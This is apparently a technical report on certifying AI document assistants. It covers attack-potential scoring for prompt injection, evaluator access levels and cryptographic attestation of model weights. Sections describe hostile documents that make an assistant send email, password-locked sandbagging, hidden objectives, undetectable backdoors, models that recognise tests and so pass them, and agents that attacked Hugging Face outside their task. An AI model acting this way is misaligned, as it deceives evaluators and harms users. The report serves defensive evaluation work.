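| Component | Points needed | Expert time that the attack must take |
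|---|---|---|
| VAN.1, VAN.2 | 10 | More than two weeks |
| VAN.3 | 14 | More than one month |
| VAN.4 | 20 | More than three months |
| VAN.5 | 25 | More than six months |

Seven hours is far less than two weeks. The institute's figures concern misuse by customers, so they don't show how long an attacker would need to develop hidden instructions in a document. But if attacks on the document assistant took about as long, the model alone could not meet even the lowest component, and the profile would have to rely on permission checks and the approval of new recipients.

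A new table for AI should have finer steps below one day, to distinguish ten minutes from seven hours. It should not lower the bands just so that current models pass, because "Moderate" would then mean something weaker for an assistant than for a firewall.

A laboratory that has a few weeks for testing can't observe an attack that takes six months. For some products, it can calculate the time instead. If a lock has a million possible codes and allows ten attempts a minute, trying them all takes about ten weeks. Under Common Criteria, evaluators must confirm such limits on attempts themselves. No similar formula exists for a language model. If evaluators fail to break one in three weeks, they can't tell whether another day would have been enough. A high rating for a model therefore mostly reflects the testers' hours and skills, which the report should state.

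### Where the five factors fit models badly

The general table combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it. For a language model these can differ greatly, because an attack may be text that took months to find and takes seconds to copy. The smartcard method rates the two phases separately. O'Donoghue gives its range of points for each factor, which allows a comparison.

Suppose several experts need five months to find an attack, using public knowledge and standard equipment, and anybody can then repeat it in a day. The general table gives this attack 24 points if opportunity is easy, so the product still meets VAN.4, which requires resistance to Moderate attackers. The smartcard method gives 14 points for finding the attack and 5 for repeating it. That method uses its own, higher bands, so a total of 19 means the product resists only Basic attackers.

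The smartcard result is more accurate for the document assistant because, once the text is public, others can repeat the attack without the months of expert work. Repeating it would score a single point on the general table, for easy opportunity.

The numbers would still need changing. O'Donoghue describes the smartcard method as heavily focused on physical attacks, and says that people apply it where its designers never intended because they have few alternatives. He also explains that scale matters because smartcards often share a secret key, so extracting it from one card can compromise a whole class of devices. Many connected devices have their own keys, and an attack on one breaks only that one unless somebody finds an easy way to repeat it. A hosted assistant is more like the smartcard, because every customer uses the same weights and one attack text may work against all of them. Unlike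 the card maker, though, the vendor can block a known attack for every customer at once.

**Knowledge.** Some attacks require white-box access. If only a few of the developer's staff can reach the weights, access to them counts as critical knowledge and adds 11 points. If the developer publishes the weights, the same attack gets no points for knowledge. A leak would also remove those points, so a hosted model's rating depends partly on how well the developer protects the weights. An attack devised on an open model sometimes works on a closed one too, and the attacker then needs no inside knowledge of the closed model.

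For a hosted model, opportunity depends largely on how many queries the vendor allows. Suppose an expert needs 10,000 queries to develop an attack. Without a limit, the expert can finish in an afternoon, and the attack scores 7, which puts the product in the bottom band. If the vendor sets a limit of 100 queries a day on its servers, the same attack takes 100 days and scores 29 (13 for time, 10 for opportunity and 6 for expertise), which puts the product in the top band.

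The improvement lasts only until the attacker opens 100 accounts. An evaluator could treat the accounts as samples of the product and add points for them, but O'Donoghue notes that the number of samples matters mainly for attacks that destroy the device, and hardly at all for remote ones. A profile that gives credit for a query limit should therefore require the vendor to enforce the limit per customer, not just per account, and the laboratory should try to bypass it.

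An attack that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts takes little skill but a lot of repetition. The basic table doesn't cover reliance on unlikely events, though evaluators may cite that reliance to justify a different rating. The profile already limits such failures by counting trials, so the rating could concentrate on attacks that work reliably once found. Attacks that depend on the victim raise a similar question. The employee has to ask the assistant to read the hostile document, which makes success less likely without making the attack harder to devise. O'Donoghue asks whether such conditions belong in the rating at all. They would make no difference for an assistant that reads every incoming document automatically.

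A general table for AI can fix some of these problems with finer time steps and separate ratings for finding an attack and repeating it. Query limits, account rules and the secrecy of the weights differ between products, so each security target would have to state them and each laboratory would have to check them.

### Security levels for weights and assurance levels for audits

Two other scales for AI also use numbered levels, and buyers could easily confuse them with attack potential.

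Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, define five security levels for protecting weights from theft. Each level corresponds to a type of attacker:

| Security level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
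| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations |

RAND's lowest level describes an attacker who is roughly one person with several days and up to $1,000. Its highest describes about a thousand specialists with years to spend and up to $1 billion. The general attack-potential table can't distinguish between attackers at the upper end, because it stops counting time after six months and has no category above "multiple experts". RAND's levels would therefore be useful in a profile for describing who might steal the weights. They apply to the developer's whole organisation, including its staff and buildings. They don't cover whether the model obeys a hostile document, which an attacker can send without stealing anything.

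*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-4 involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Each level requires more access than the one below. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers among them.

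AALs are closer to Common Criteria's EALs than to attack potential, because they grade the evidence about a product rather than its resistance to attack. An auditor working at AAL-4 could be highly confident that a model's safeguards fail within an hour. A vendor could protect its weights at SL4, pass an audit at AAL-1 and still sell a document assistant that an attack rated at 8 points can defeat. A company choosing that assistant would need all three results, but the attack rating would matter most for the security of its mailbox.

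## What evaluators can establish without the weights

Evaluators can certify many ordinary products without seeing their source code. Common Criteria (2022) first requires source code at EAL4, through a component called ADV_IMP.1. Below that level, evaluators rely on the product itself and on documents about it:

- At EAL1, they examine the product as a customer receives it, and should be able to finish without any help from the developer.
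- At EAL2, the developer has to supply design information and test results, but the level still suits products whose complete development record isn't readily available, such as legacy systems.
- At EAL3, the developer must keep the source code under version control, but doesn't have to hand it over.

The 2026 edition probably keeps this threshold, because ISO/IEC lists the main changes to this part of the standard as updated terminology and corrected mistakes.

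This precedent helps developers who want to keep their weights private, but it limits the assurance a certificate can provide. At EAL2 and EAL3, a product has to withstand only Basic attackers (VAN.2). At EAL4, evaluators use the source code to search for vulnerabilities, and the product must withstand Enhanced-Basic attackers (VAN.3). If weights count as source code, a laboratory that never sees them could evaluate the document assistant only up to VAN.2 under these packages.

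### Whether weights are like source code

Common Criteria defines the "implementation representation" as the least abstract representation of a product's security functions, the one developers use to create them. For a firewall, this is the source code. Weights fit the definition fairly well, since a server can run them without further design work. But one could also call the training data and code the source, and the weights the equivalent of a compiled program.

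Evaluators find the part of the code, such as a login module, that implements a function in the design, and check that it works as described. At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer also has to map all of the source code to the design. Common Criteria calls for understandable code, and gives the number of decision points and logical paths as one possible measure of complexity.

Nobody can do this with the weights of a large language model. Evaluators with a copy of the assistant's weights could not begin the check, because no block of numbers corresponds to "treat instructions in documents as text". The manual's example criteria for well-structured code are for procedural software, which runs as a sequence of instructions. For other technologies, including object-oriented programs and smart-card processors, evaluators should ask the certification body what counts as well structured, but there is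 no accepted answer for a language model.

Evaluators can use a model's weights to run experiments, such as calculating how a small change to an input would affect the output, altering the model's internal activity during a run, or training the model further and seeing what changes. Many of these experiments require less access than a copy of the weights would give, so a profile should specify the experiments it needs rather than extend the EAL4 rule to the weights themselves.

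### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access. A profile needs finer distinctions, because a vendor may grant one kind of access and refuse another. For each kind, the table gives an example of a requirement that evaluators can check with that access and one that they can't.

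| Access | What evaluators get | Can decide | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | An ordinary account | The assistant sends an email in at most 0.1% of trials with hostile documents | No secret phrase changes the assistant's behaviour |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next word | The chance of reciting a particular training record is below one in a billion | The model never requests an email that the employee did not ask for |
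| Fine-tuning interface | A way to train the model on new examples on the vendor's servers | Training on 100 chosen examples does not remove the model's refusals | The certified version stays within its failure limit |
| Version without safeguards | The model without its filters or its training to refuse | The model scores above a capability threshold that triggers extra requirements | The filters that customers use stop 95% of attacks |
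| Reasoning traces | The text that the model writes before it answers | The model mentions being tested in fewer than 1% of trials | The model's stated reasons are its real ones |
| Internal activations | The numbers that the model computes while it processes an input | A detector that reads these numbers flags 95% of hostile documents | The model has no hidden objective |
| Copy of the weights | The file itself | The file matches the fingerprint in the security target | The vendor's servers run this file |

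Output probabilities help when evaluators are concerned about one exact piece of text, as in the forecasts of rare failures. An unrequested email could take too many forms for evaluators to add up all their probabilities.

A version without safeguards lets evaluators study the parts of a product separately. Suppose the document assistant ignores the instructions in 500 hostile documents. Evaluators who can only query the product can't tell whether the model resisted the instructions or a filter removed them. If only the filter stopped them, the model will follow the instructions of an attacker who gets past it.

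Reasoning traces are more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which is strong evidence of a problem. But a trace that shows no problem proves little because, as Casper and colleagues point out, language models' explanations of their decisions often don't reflect how the models made them.

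More access to the model doesn't always provide more evidence about the product. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the access listed in the last row of the table, but not the vendor's filters, permission checks or system prompt. An ordinary account would be more useful for testing whether the hosted assistant leaks email.

### Evidence about how the vendor built the product

Some evidence requires no access to the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to evidence such as training data, source code, design documents and the results of the developer's own tests. A complete copy of the weights doesn't replace this evidence, since the weights contain no record of who supplied the training data.

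Training records, if complete, could show whether the vendor meets a requirement not to train on customers' mailboxes. They could also show which suppliers could have poisoned the data. Evaluators can't use them to find out how often the assistant obeys a hostile document, because nobody can work that out from the training data. Internal test results let evaluators see what the vendor has already tried, so they can spend their limited time on something else.

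Evaluators can also witness tests, choosing the inputs and watching the vendor's staff run them on an internal version of the model. This would suit a version without safeguards, which a vendor might not want to make available outside its offices. The arrangement resembles existing practice, since evaluators confirm some of the developer's test results from EAL2 upwards and all of them at EAL7.

All this evidence comes from the vendor, who may leave out a failed test or run the witnessed test on a different model. A profile can make either riskier by requiring the vendor to sign a statement that the records are complete. Casper and colleagues argue that documentation makes it easier to hold developers accountable, particularly when regulators can impose penalties.

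### The argument that queries are not enough

In January 2024, outside audits of private models mostly relied on queries. Casper and colleagues made the first full argument that this was inadequate. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a failure.

White-box access allows a more systematic search for inputs that cause failures. An attack algorithm can work towards one by using the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Researchers used this method on an open model to develop several attacks that also worked on closed models, and these were among the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

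Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only look for signs of this in the answers. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information.

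*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents query access as the minimum for an informative audit and gives several advantages. The same method works for any model, auditors can examine cases that haven't yet come up in use, and the risk of a leak is lower than with stronger access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the vendor gives auditors and customers the same version and the model behaves the same way for both.

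White-box methods also have less of an advantage for language models than for image recognition. Gradients are harder to use with text than with pixels because text consists of separate words. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-based attacks are competitive, that people write some of the most effective ones by hand, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect.

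Profile writers can decide how much access evaluators will need by how they word a requirement. Random trials are enough to support the 0.1% limit because it concerns a described population of hostile documents, but no number of trials can establish that no secret phrase affects the assistant, since that requirement covers every possible input. Profile writers can't always choose the wording that is easier to test, because an attacker needs only one input that works.

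Access beyond queries helps evaluators of a hosted product make up for their lack of time. Most attackers have only query access, but they can take months, while a laboratory has a few weeks. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless they know what access the auditors had. A certification report should therefore state what access the evaluators had.

### Experiments that compare kinds of access

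In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden property and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not admit to. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the objective, using behavioural attacks, interpretability tools and searches of the data. The fourth team had only query access and did not find it.

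The result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights alone helped, because the unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well. A developer might give a laboratory its training data but keep the weights private, and the experiment doesn't show how well a team would do with that access.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes five models, some of which performed below their true ability unless the user supplied a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 samples. Such a difference showed that the model was hiding an ability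 rather than lacking it. For example, the password might turn 12 wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones, a 10-point gain that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The game also included benign models to test whether investigators would make false accusations.

The investigating team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the benign models. Query-based methods failed when a sandbagger convincingly imitated a weaker model. Methods that used activations did somewhat better, but could also be fooled. Further training was the best way to recover the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. However, training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

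If a profile has optional requirements that apply above a capability threshold, a laboratory that can only query a sandbagging model could mistakenly place it below the threshold. Profile writers can avoid false accusations by defining the threshold as performance after a small, fixed amount of training. The laboratory then has to measure what the model can do, but doesn't have to decide whether the model was sandbagging. Evaluators need a fine-tuning interface for this, but not a copy of the weights.

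Results from a larger collection of test models were more favourable to querying. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Direct questions about these behaviours don't reveal them. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts for the target, and this works through an ordinary account.

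Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success in uncovering hidden behaviours depended heavily on how they had trained the models. The behaviours were easier to find in models trained on synthetic documents than in those trained on demonstrations, and harder to find when models had been better trained not to disclose them. Evaluators of a real product don't know how a hidden behaviour might have got there, so they can't tell how much to trust a search that finds nothing.

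Certification bodies could test laboratories using collections of models with planted behaviours, like the one Sheshadri and colleagues built. A laboratory would have to find a stated share of these behaviours, using the access that the profile allows, before anyone relied on its negative results. Each test would need new models, because Sheshadri and colleagues have made theirs public.

### Backdoors that evaluators cannot find

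A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can add one that no practical number of queries will reveal. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the trigger amounts to a valid signature, finding it by trial and error is as hard as forging one, which takes about 2^128 attempts at the usual strength of these schemes. The construction works for any machine-learning model.

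Access to the weights doesn't always reveal a backdoor. For certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features of the data, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that remains undetectable to someone with the architecture, the weights and the training data. The developer can plant it while using the prescribed data and algorithm, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers specific algorithms much simpler than the training of a large language model, so it doesn't show that every model could contain such a backdoor. It does mean that no general inspection method is guaranteed to find every backdoor.

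The danger is smaller when the attacker can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training has to teach the model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the backdoor fires on 98% of triggers and wrongly fires on 1% of other inputs, the defender can expect to recover a rule that is wrong at most 2% of the time. So an attacker could not install a rule too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no effective backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

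However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which usually come from adversarial testing or incident investigations. A laboratory evaluating a new product may have none. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover backdoors planted by editing the weights or controlling the randomness of training, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

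The important distinction for a profile is who the attacker is. If the attacker supplies training data, evaluators can examine the records and, after an incident, reconstruct the trigger, but if the attacker is the developer, no amount of testing is enough. A profile could require the developer to take its random numbers from a public source and keep enough records for someone to repeat the training. This would remove one hiding place, but repeating the training of a large model is very expensive. Otherwise, the profile has to assume that the developer is honest, and it should state this assumption openly.

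### Models that can recognise a test

Even without a backdoor, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

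A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently during one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reports that the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that it associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some experiments. This suggests that awareness of the test had improved the earlier results. The experiment needed access to activations, so a laboratory with only query access couldn't have repeated it. Models have become much more capable since 2025, and these figures probably understate how well current ones recognise tests.

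A model that can recognise tests may get a certificate it would otherwise be denied. Suppose that the document assistant recognises 80% of the laboratory's hostile trials as tests and never fails in them. In the other 20%, as in real use, it fails 0.2% of the time, which is twice the limit. Its failure rate across all the trials would average 0.04%, or about four failures in 10,600 trials. The laboratory allows five, so the assistant would pass about three times in four. If it couldn't recognise tests, it would average about 21 failures and have almost no chance of passing.

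Evaluators with query access can still reduce the problem by using mailboxes with years of realistic correspondence rather than a dozen invented messages. They can also show the model a mixture of trial sessions and real sessions from consenting customers, and ask it which are which. If it scores well above 0.5, the trials need to be more realistic. A score near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might notice the difference without reporting it.

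### What access the EU can demand

A laboratory's access normally depends on its contract with the vendor. Regulators may have stronger rights. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, is the usual way for software to query a hosted model. The article doesn't mention weights. "Further appropriate technical means" could cover activations or a fine-tuning interface, and perhaps a copy of the weights, but a developer could dispute that reading.

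The Commission can use this power to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, if the information the developer has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request must include its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing access, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the power applies from 2 August 2026.

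Article 92 gives evaluators no rights outside a Commission investigation, so it does not help a laboratory that is certifying a document assistant. But a developer that builds a secure way for the Commission's experts to examine its model could give laboratories the same access at little extra cost.

### What queries and documents can settle for the document assistant

Many of the assistant's requirements don't depend on the weights. The table assumes that the laboratory has an ordinary account, design documents, training records and the source code of the conventional software, but nothing from inside the model.

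| Requirement | Evidence | Can the laboratory settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold email to new recipients for approval, and show the real address and text | The mail connector's source code, and attempts to get past it | Yes |
| Enforce the employee's permissions and keep a log that the model can't alter | Source code and conventional tests | Yes |
| Cap the work that one document can cause | Source code and documents written to cause long processing | Yes |
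| Answer questions about ordinary documents wrongly at most 5% of the time | 500 trials | Yes, for the mix of documents tested |
| Send an email in at most 0.1% of trials with hostile documents | 10,600 trials | Only for similar attacks, and if the model behaves the same way outside tests |
| Resist a skilled attacker who looks for new wordings | Attempts by the laboratory's experts | Only in part, because failing to find an attack proves little |
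| Contain no behaviour planted during training | Training records and checks on suppliers | No |
| Run the certified version of the weights | The version number that the service reports | No |

The vendor can give the laboratory the mail connector's source code without revealing anything about the weights. A profile could therefore require EAL4 evidence, including source code, for the connectors and permission checks, and EAL2 evidence for the model. Buyers would have to read the two results separately, because the deeper evidence about the connectors doesn't make the model more trustworthy.

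This division works best when the conventional software limits what the model can do. The approval step would hold an email to a stranger even if a planted trigger had caused it, but it would not hold an email to a regular supplier.

The last row of the table matters for all the behavioural results, because the vendor could silently replace the certified model after the evaluation. Repeated queries might reveal a large change in behaviour, but a small increase in the failure rate would take thousands of new trials to detect. To confirm that the model is the same, evaluators need evidence from the servers that run it.

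## Checks run on the weights without disclosing them

The vendor of the document assistant can let others check its model and servers while keeping the weights private. Suppose a laboratory reports five failures in 10,600 trials. A buyer who wants to rely on that figure needs to know whether the laboratory ran the stated test correctly, whether it tested the stated model, and whether customers get that model today. A laboratory with an ordinary account can vouch for the first, but it has only the vendor's word for the other two.

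The main techniques differ in which of these questions they answer. In the table, a trusted execution environment is a processor region that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything else about the secret inputs.

| Technique | Was the test run correctly? | Was it run on the stated model? | Do customers get that model? |
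|---|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint of the weights | No answer | No answer, but the vendor can't change its claim later | No answer |
| Audit in a trusted execution environment | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Only if the service runs in one too |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the steps it covers | Yes | Only for the replies that the vendor proves |
| Statistical test of the interface | No answer | No answer | Some evidence |
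| Evaluators at the developer's site | Yes, if they run it or watch | Usually, from internal records | Only while they can inspect the live service |

### Commitments to the weights

Most of these techniques start with a commitment, a short value that the vendor publishes to bind itself to one set of weights. The simplest kind is a hash, which a security target can also use to identify the weights. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, so the vendor can't later pass off another model as the committed one.

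A plain hash doesn't reveal the weights, but someone with a copy of a suspected model could hash it and see whether the hashes match. A vendor can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation.

Proof systems often use a Merkle tree to commit to the weight file. The vendor cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. To show that a piece belongs to the committed file, the vendor reveals that piece and one hash from each level of the tree. For a file of a million pieces, the vendor reveals 20 hashes, and the other pieces stay private.

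The developer should publish its commitment to the weights before it sees the test inputs. Otherwise, it could train a special version to do well on them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the auditor choose the measure and the range of acceptable scores first. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test inputs last.

If the vendor of the document assistant removed a filter, or deleted the line in the system prompt about instructions in documents, the hash of the weights would stay the same. The vendor should therefore make a release list with the hash of every part inside the evaluation boundary, and commit to the whole list.

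### An audit in a trusted execution environment

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit for a developer who won't share the weights and an evaluator who won't share the tests. It works as follows:

1. The protected environment starts from a public software image and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation, which is a statement of the software it loaded and the public key that belongs to it.
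2. The developer and the evaluator compare the attestation with the published image, and check the signature using the chip maker's public key.
3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the environment can read them. The evaluator does the same with the test code and test data.
4. The environment decrypts everything, computes the hashes, and runs the tests in a sandbox, which keeps the evaluator's code from interfering with the rest of the software.
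5. A single overall result leaves the environment. The chip signs a second attestation that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and the environment publishes it in a public log.

The developer can then serve customers from another environment of the same kind. That environment's software fetches the audit's attestation from the log and shuts down if the hash of the loaded weights doesn't match the one in the attestation. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A customer can verify this statement to answer all three questions.

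Because the vendor never sees the test documents, the laboratory can also reuse them in later evaluations. The model still processes them, however, and may detect that it is being tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic replies. Memory was limited, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each.

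| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The protection reduced speed by only about 10%. Nearly all of the slowdown came from running a language model on an ordinary processor, which the enclave required. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the price without the enclave. With the enclave, the price is about 48 times that of a GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, 10,600 trials of 1,000 tokens each would take one machine 67 days.

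Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but left that for future work. They also noted that such GPUs could not yet share one protected model between them, which would exclude the largest models. Developers have their own reason to solve this, because the same protection makes weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces a research paper on tools for securing its weights and its users' data.

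The design also allows a developer to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was derived from the full one. A profile should not allow this, because the two models may behave differently even when the attestation is correct.

These checks depend entirely on the security of the chip. Researchers have broken protected environments by exploiting side channels (indirect clues such as timing), interfering with the software, and making two memory addresses refer to the same place. Attestations cover the firmware, so customers can reject machines with a known flaw but not those with an unreported one. A vendor that runs its own servers also has unlimited access to the hardware, which scores zero points in the attack-potential table.

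The chip maker could sign false attestations. In the prototype, Amazon both made the protected hardware and operated the cloud, so a party that distrusted Amazon would gain little. The parties could run the audit on hardware from two makers. A false result would then go undetected only if both makers' hardware produced it, but a break in either maker's hardware would expose the weights and the tests.

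The result itself also leaks a little information. A count of failures in 10,600 trials carries at most 14 bits, while the compressed weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 32 billion bits. An evaluator with malicious test code would therefore need an enormous number of audits to extract a useful part of the model. Full transcripts would reveal far more, since a competitor could train an imitation of the model on them.

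### How to prove a benchmark result

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration for benchmark results on many kinds of model. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is right. A setup step produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the model normally on each test item, then computes a proof that weights with the published hash produce the recorded output from that input. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers.

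The developer encodes the calculation as polynomials and commits to them. Checking is fast because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree on at most *d* points, so a checker who picks one point at random will almost certainly notice a false calculation. If the degree is a million and there are 2^124 points to choose from, the chance of missing the error is about one in 2^104.

South and colleagues let the developer deliver a reply at once and prove it later, or only when a customer challenges it. The developer fails a challenge if it can't produce the proof. Random challenges can catch a developer who cheats only occasionally. If the developer secretly uses another model for 5% of requests, 59 random challenges have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of those requests.

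The published proofs may still contain the model's outputs. The developer can keep these outputs private by adding another proof that they produce the stated score, but this takes more computation.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. In its system, ZkAudit, the developer publishes commitments to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. A user can then send the developer any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof. Checking whether a training set of about 1,000 flower photographs contained a copyright holder's pictures cost $108.

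ZkAudit takes the order of the training examples from a public source of random numbers, so a developer has less freedom to plant a backdoor by choosing the randomness. Nobody has to repeat the training to check this. But proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, for an image classifier far smaller than a language model. The proof also can't show that the data was harmless, because a developer who trained correctly on poisoned data would still have a valid proof.

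South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the laboratory's hostile documents contain only clumsy attacks, even a valid proof that the model resisted them all is no evidence of how it would handle a skilled attacker.

### Proving times in 2026

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single inference took 46 minutes. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive, but two groups had produced such proofs by November.

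Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, generated proofs for replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare have a system that works on Llama 4 Maverick, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

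| Source of the figures | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one inference | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, on zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds, main operations only | Under half a second | Yes |
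| Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
| Help Net Security, on FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 17 seconds | Yes |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work. They show, however, that the resources needed are no longer the main obstacle to proving a test result. If each of the assistant's 10,600 trials fitted into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would need about 27 hours on one H100 GPU to prove them all. The proofs would take up 199 gigabytes, and the laboratory would spend about 50 hours checking them. Solberg gives a price of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so the whole test would cost about $680.

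Proving every reply to every customer is another matter. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software.

The context limit is a more serious problem because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A contract, together with the system prompt and a few search results, would be much longer. Solberg has proved a sequence of 16,384 tokens, but without hiding the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a private model's weights, and one run of the assistant's hostile trials would require more than half that many.

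Both systems also prove results for a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from what vendors normally run. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, but language models usually compute with floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on details such as how many requests the server handles together. A rounding difference can change one word, which can alter the rest of the reply.

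The replacement changes the output. Solberg's version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, it scores within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a general-knowledge benchmark. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary serving matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A failed match therefore doesn't prove that a vendor swapped the model. To use this check, the vendor would have to put the whole-number version into service, and the laboratory would have to run its trials on that version.

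Buyers should also ask how much of a reply a proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request. It can check every token, but according to Solberg, that check uses a looser standard than matching the model's first choice, and a vendor could still cut a reply short and prove the shorter version. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including random sampling and the rule for when to stop.

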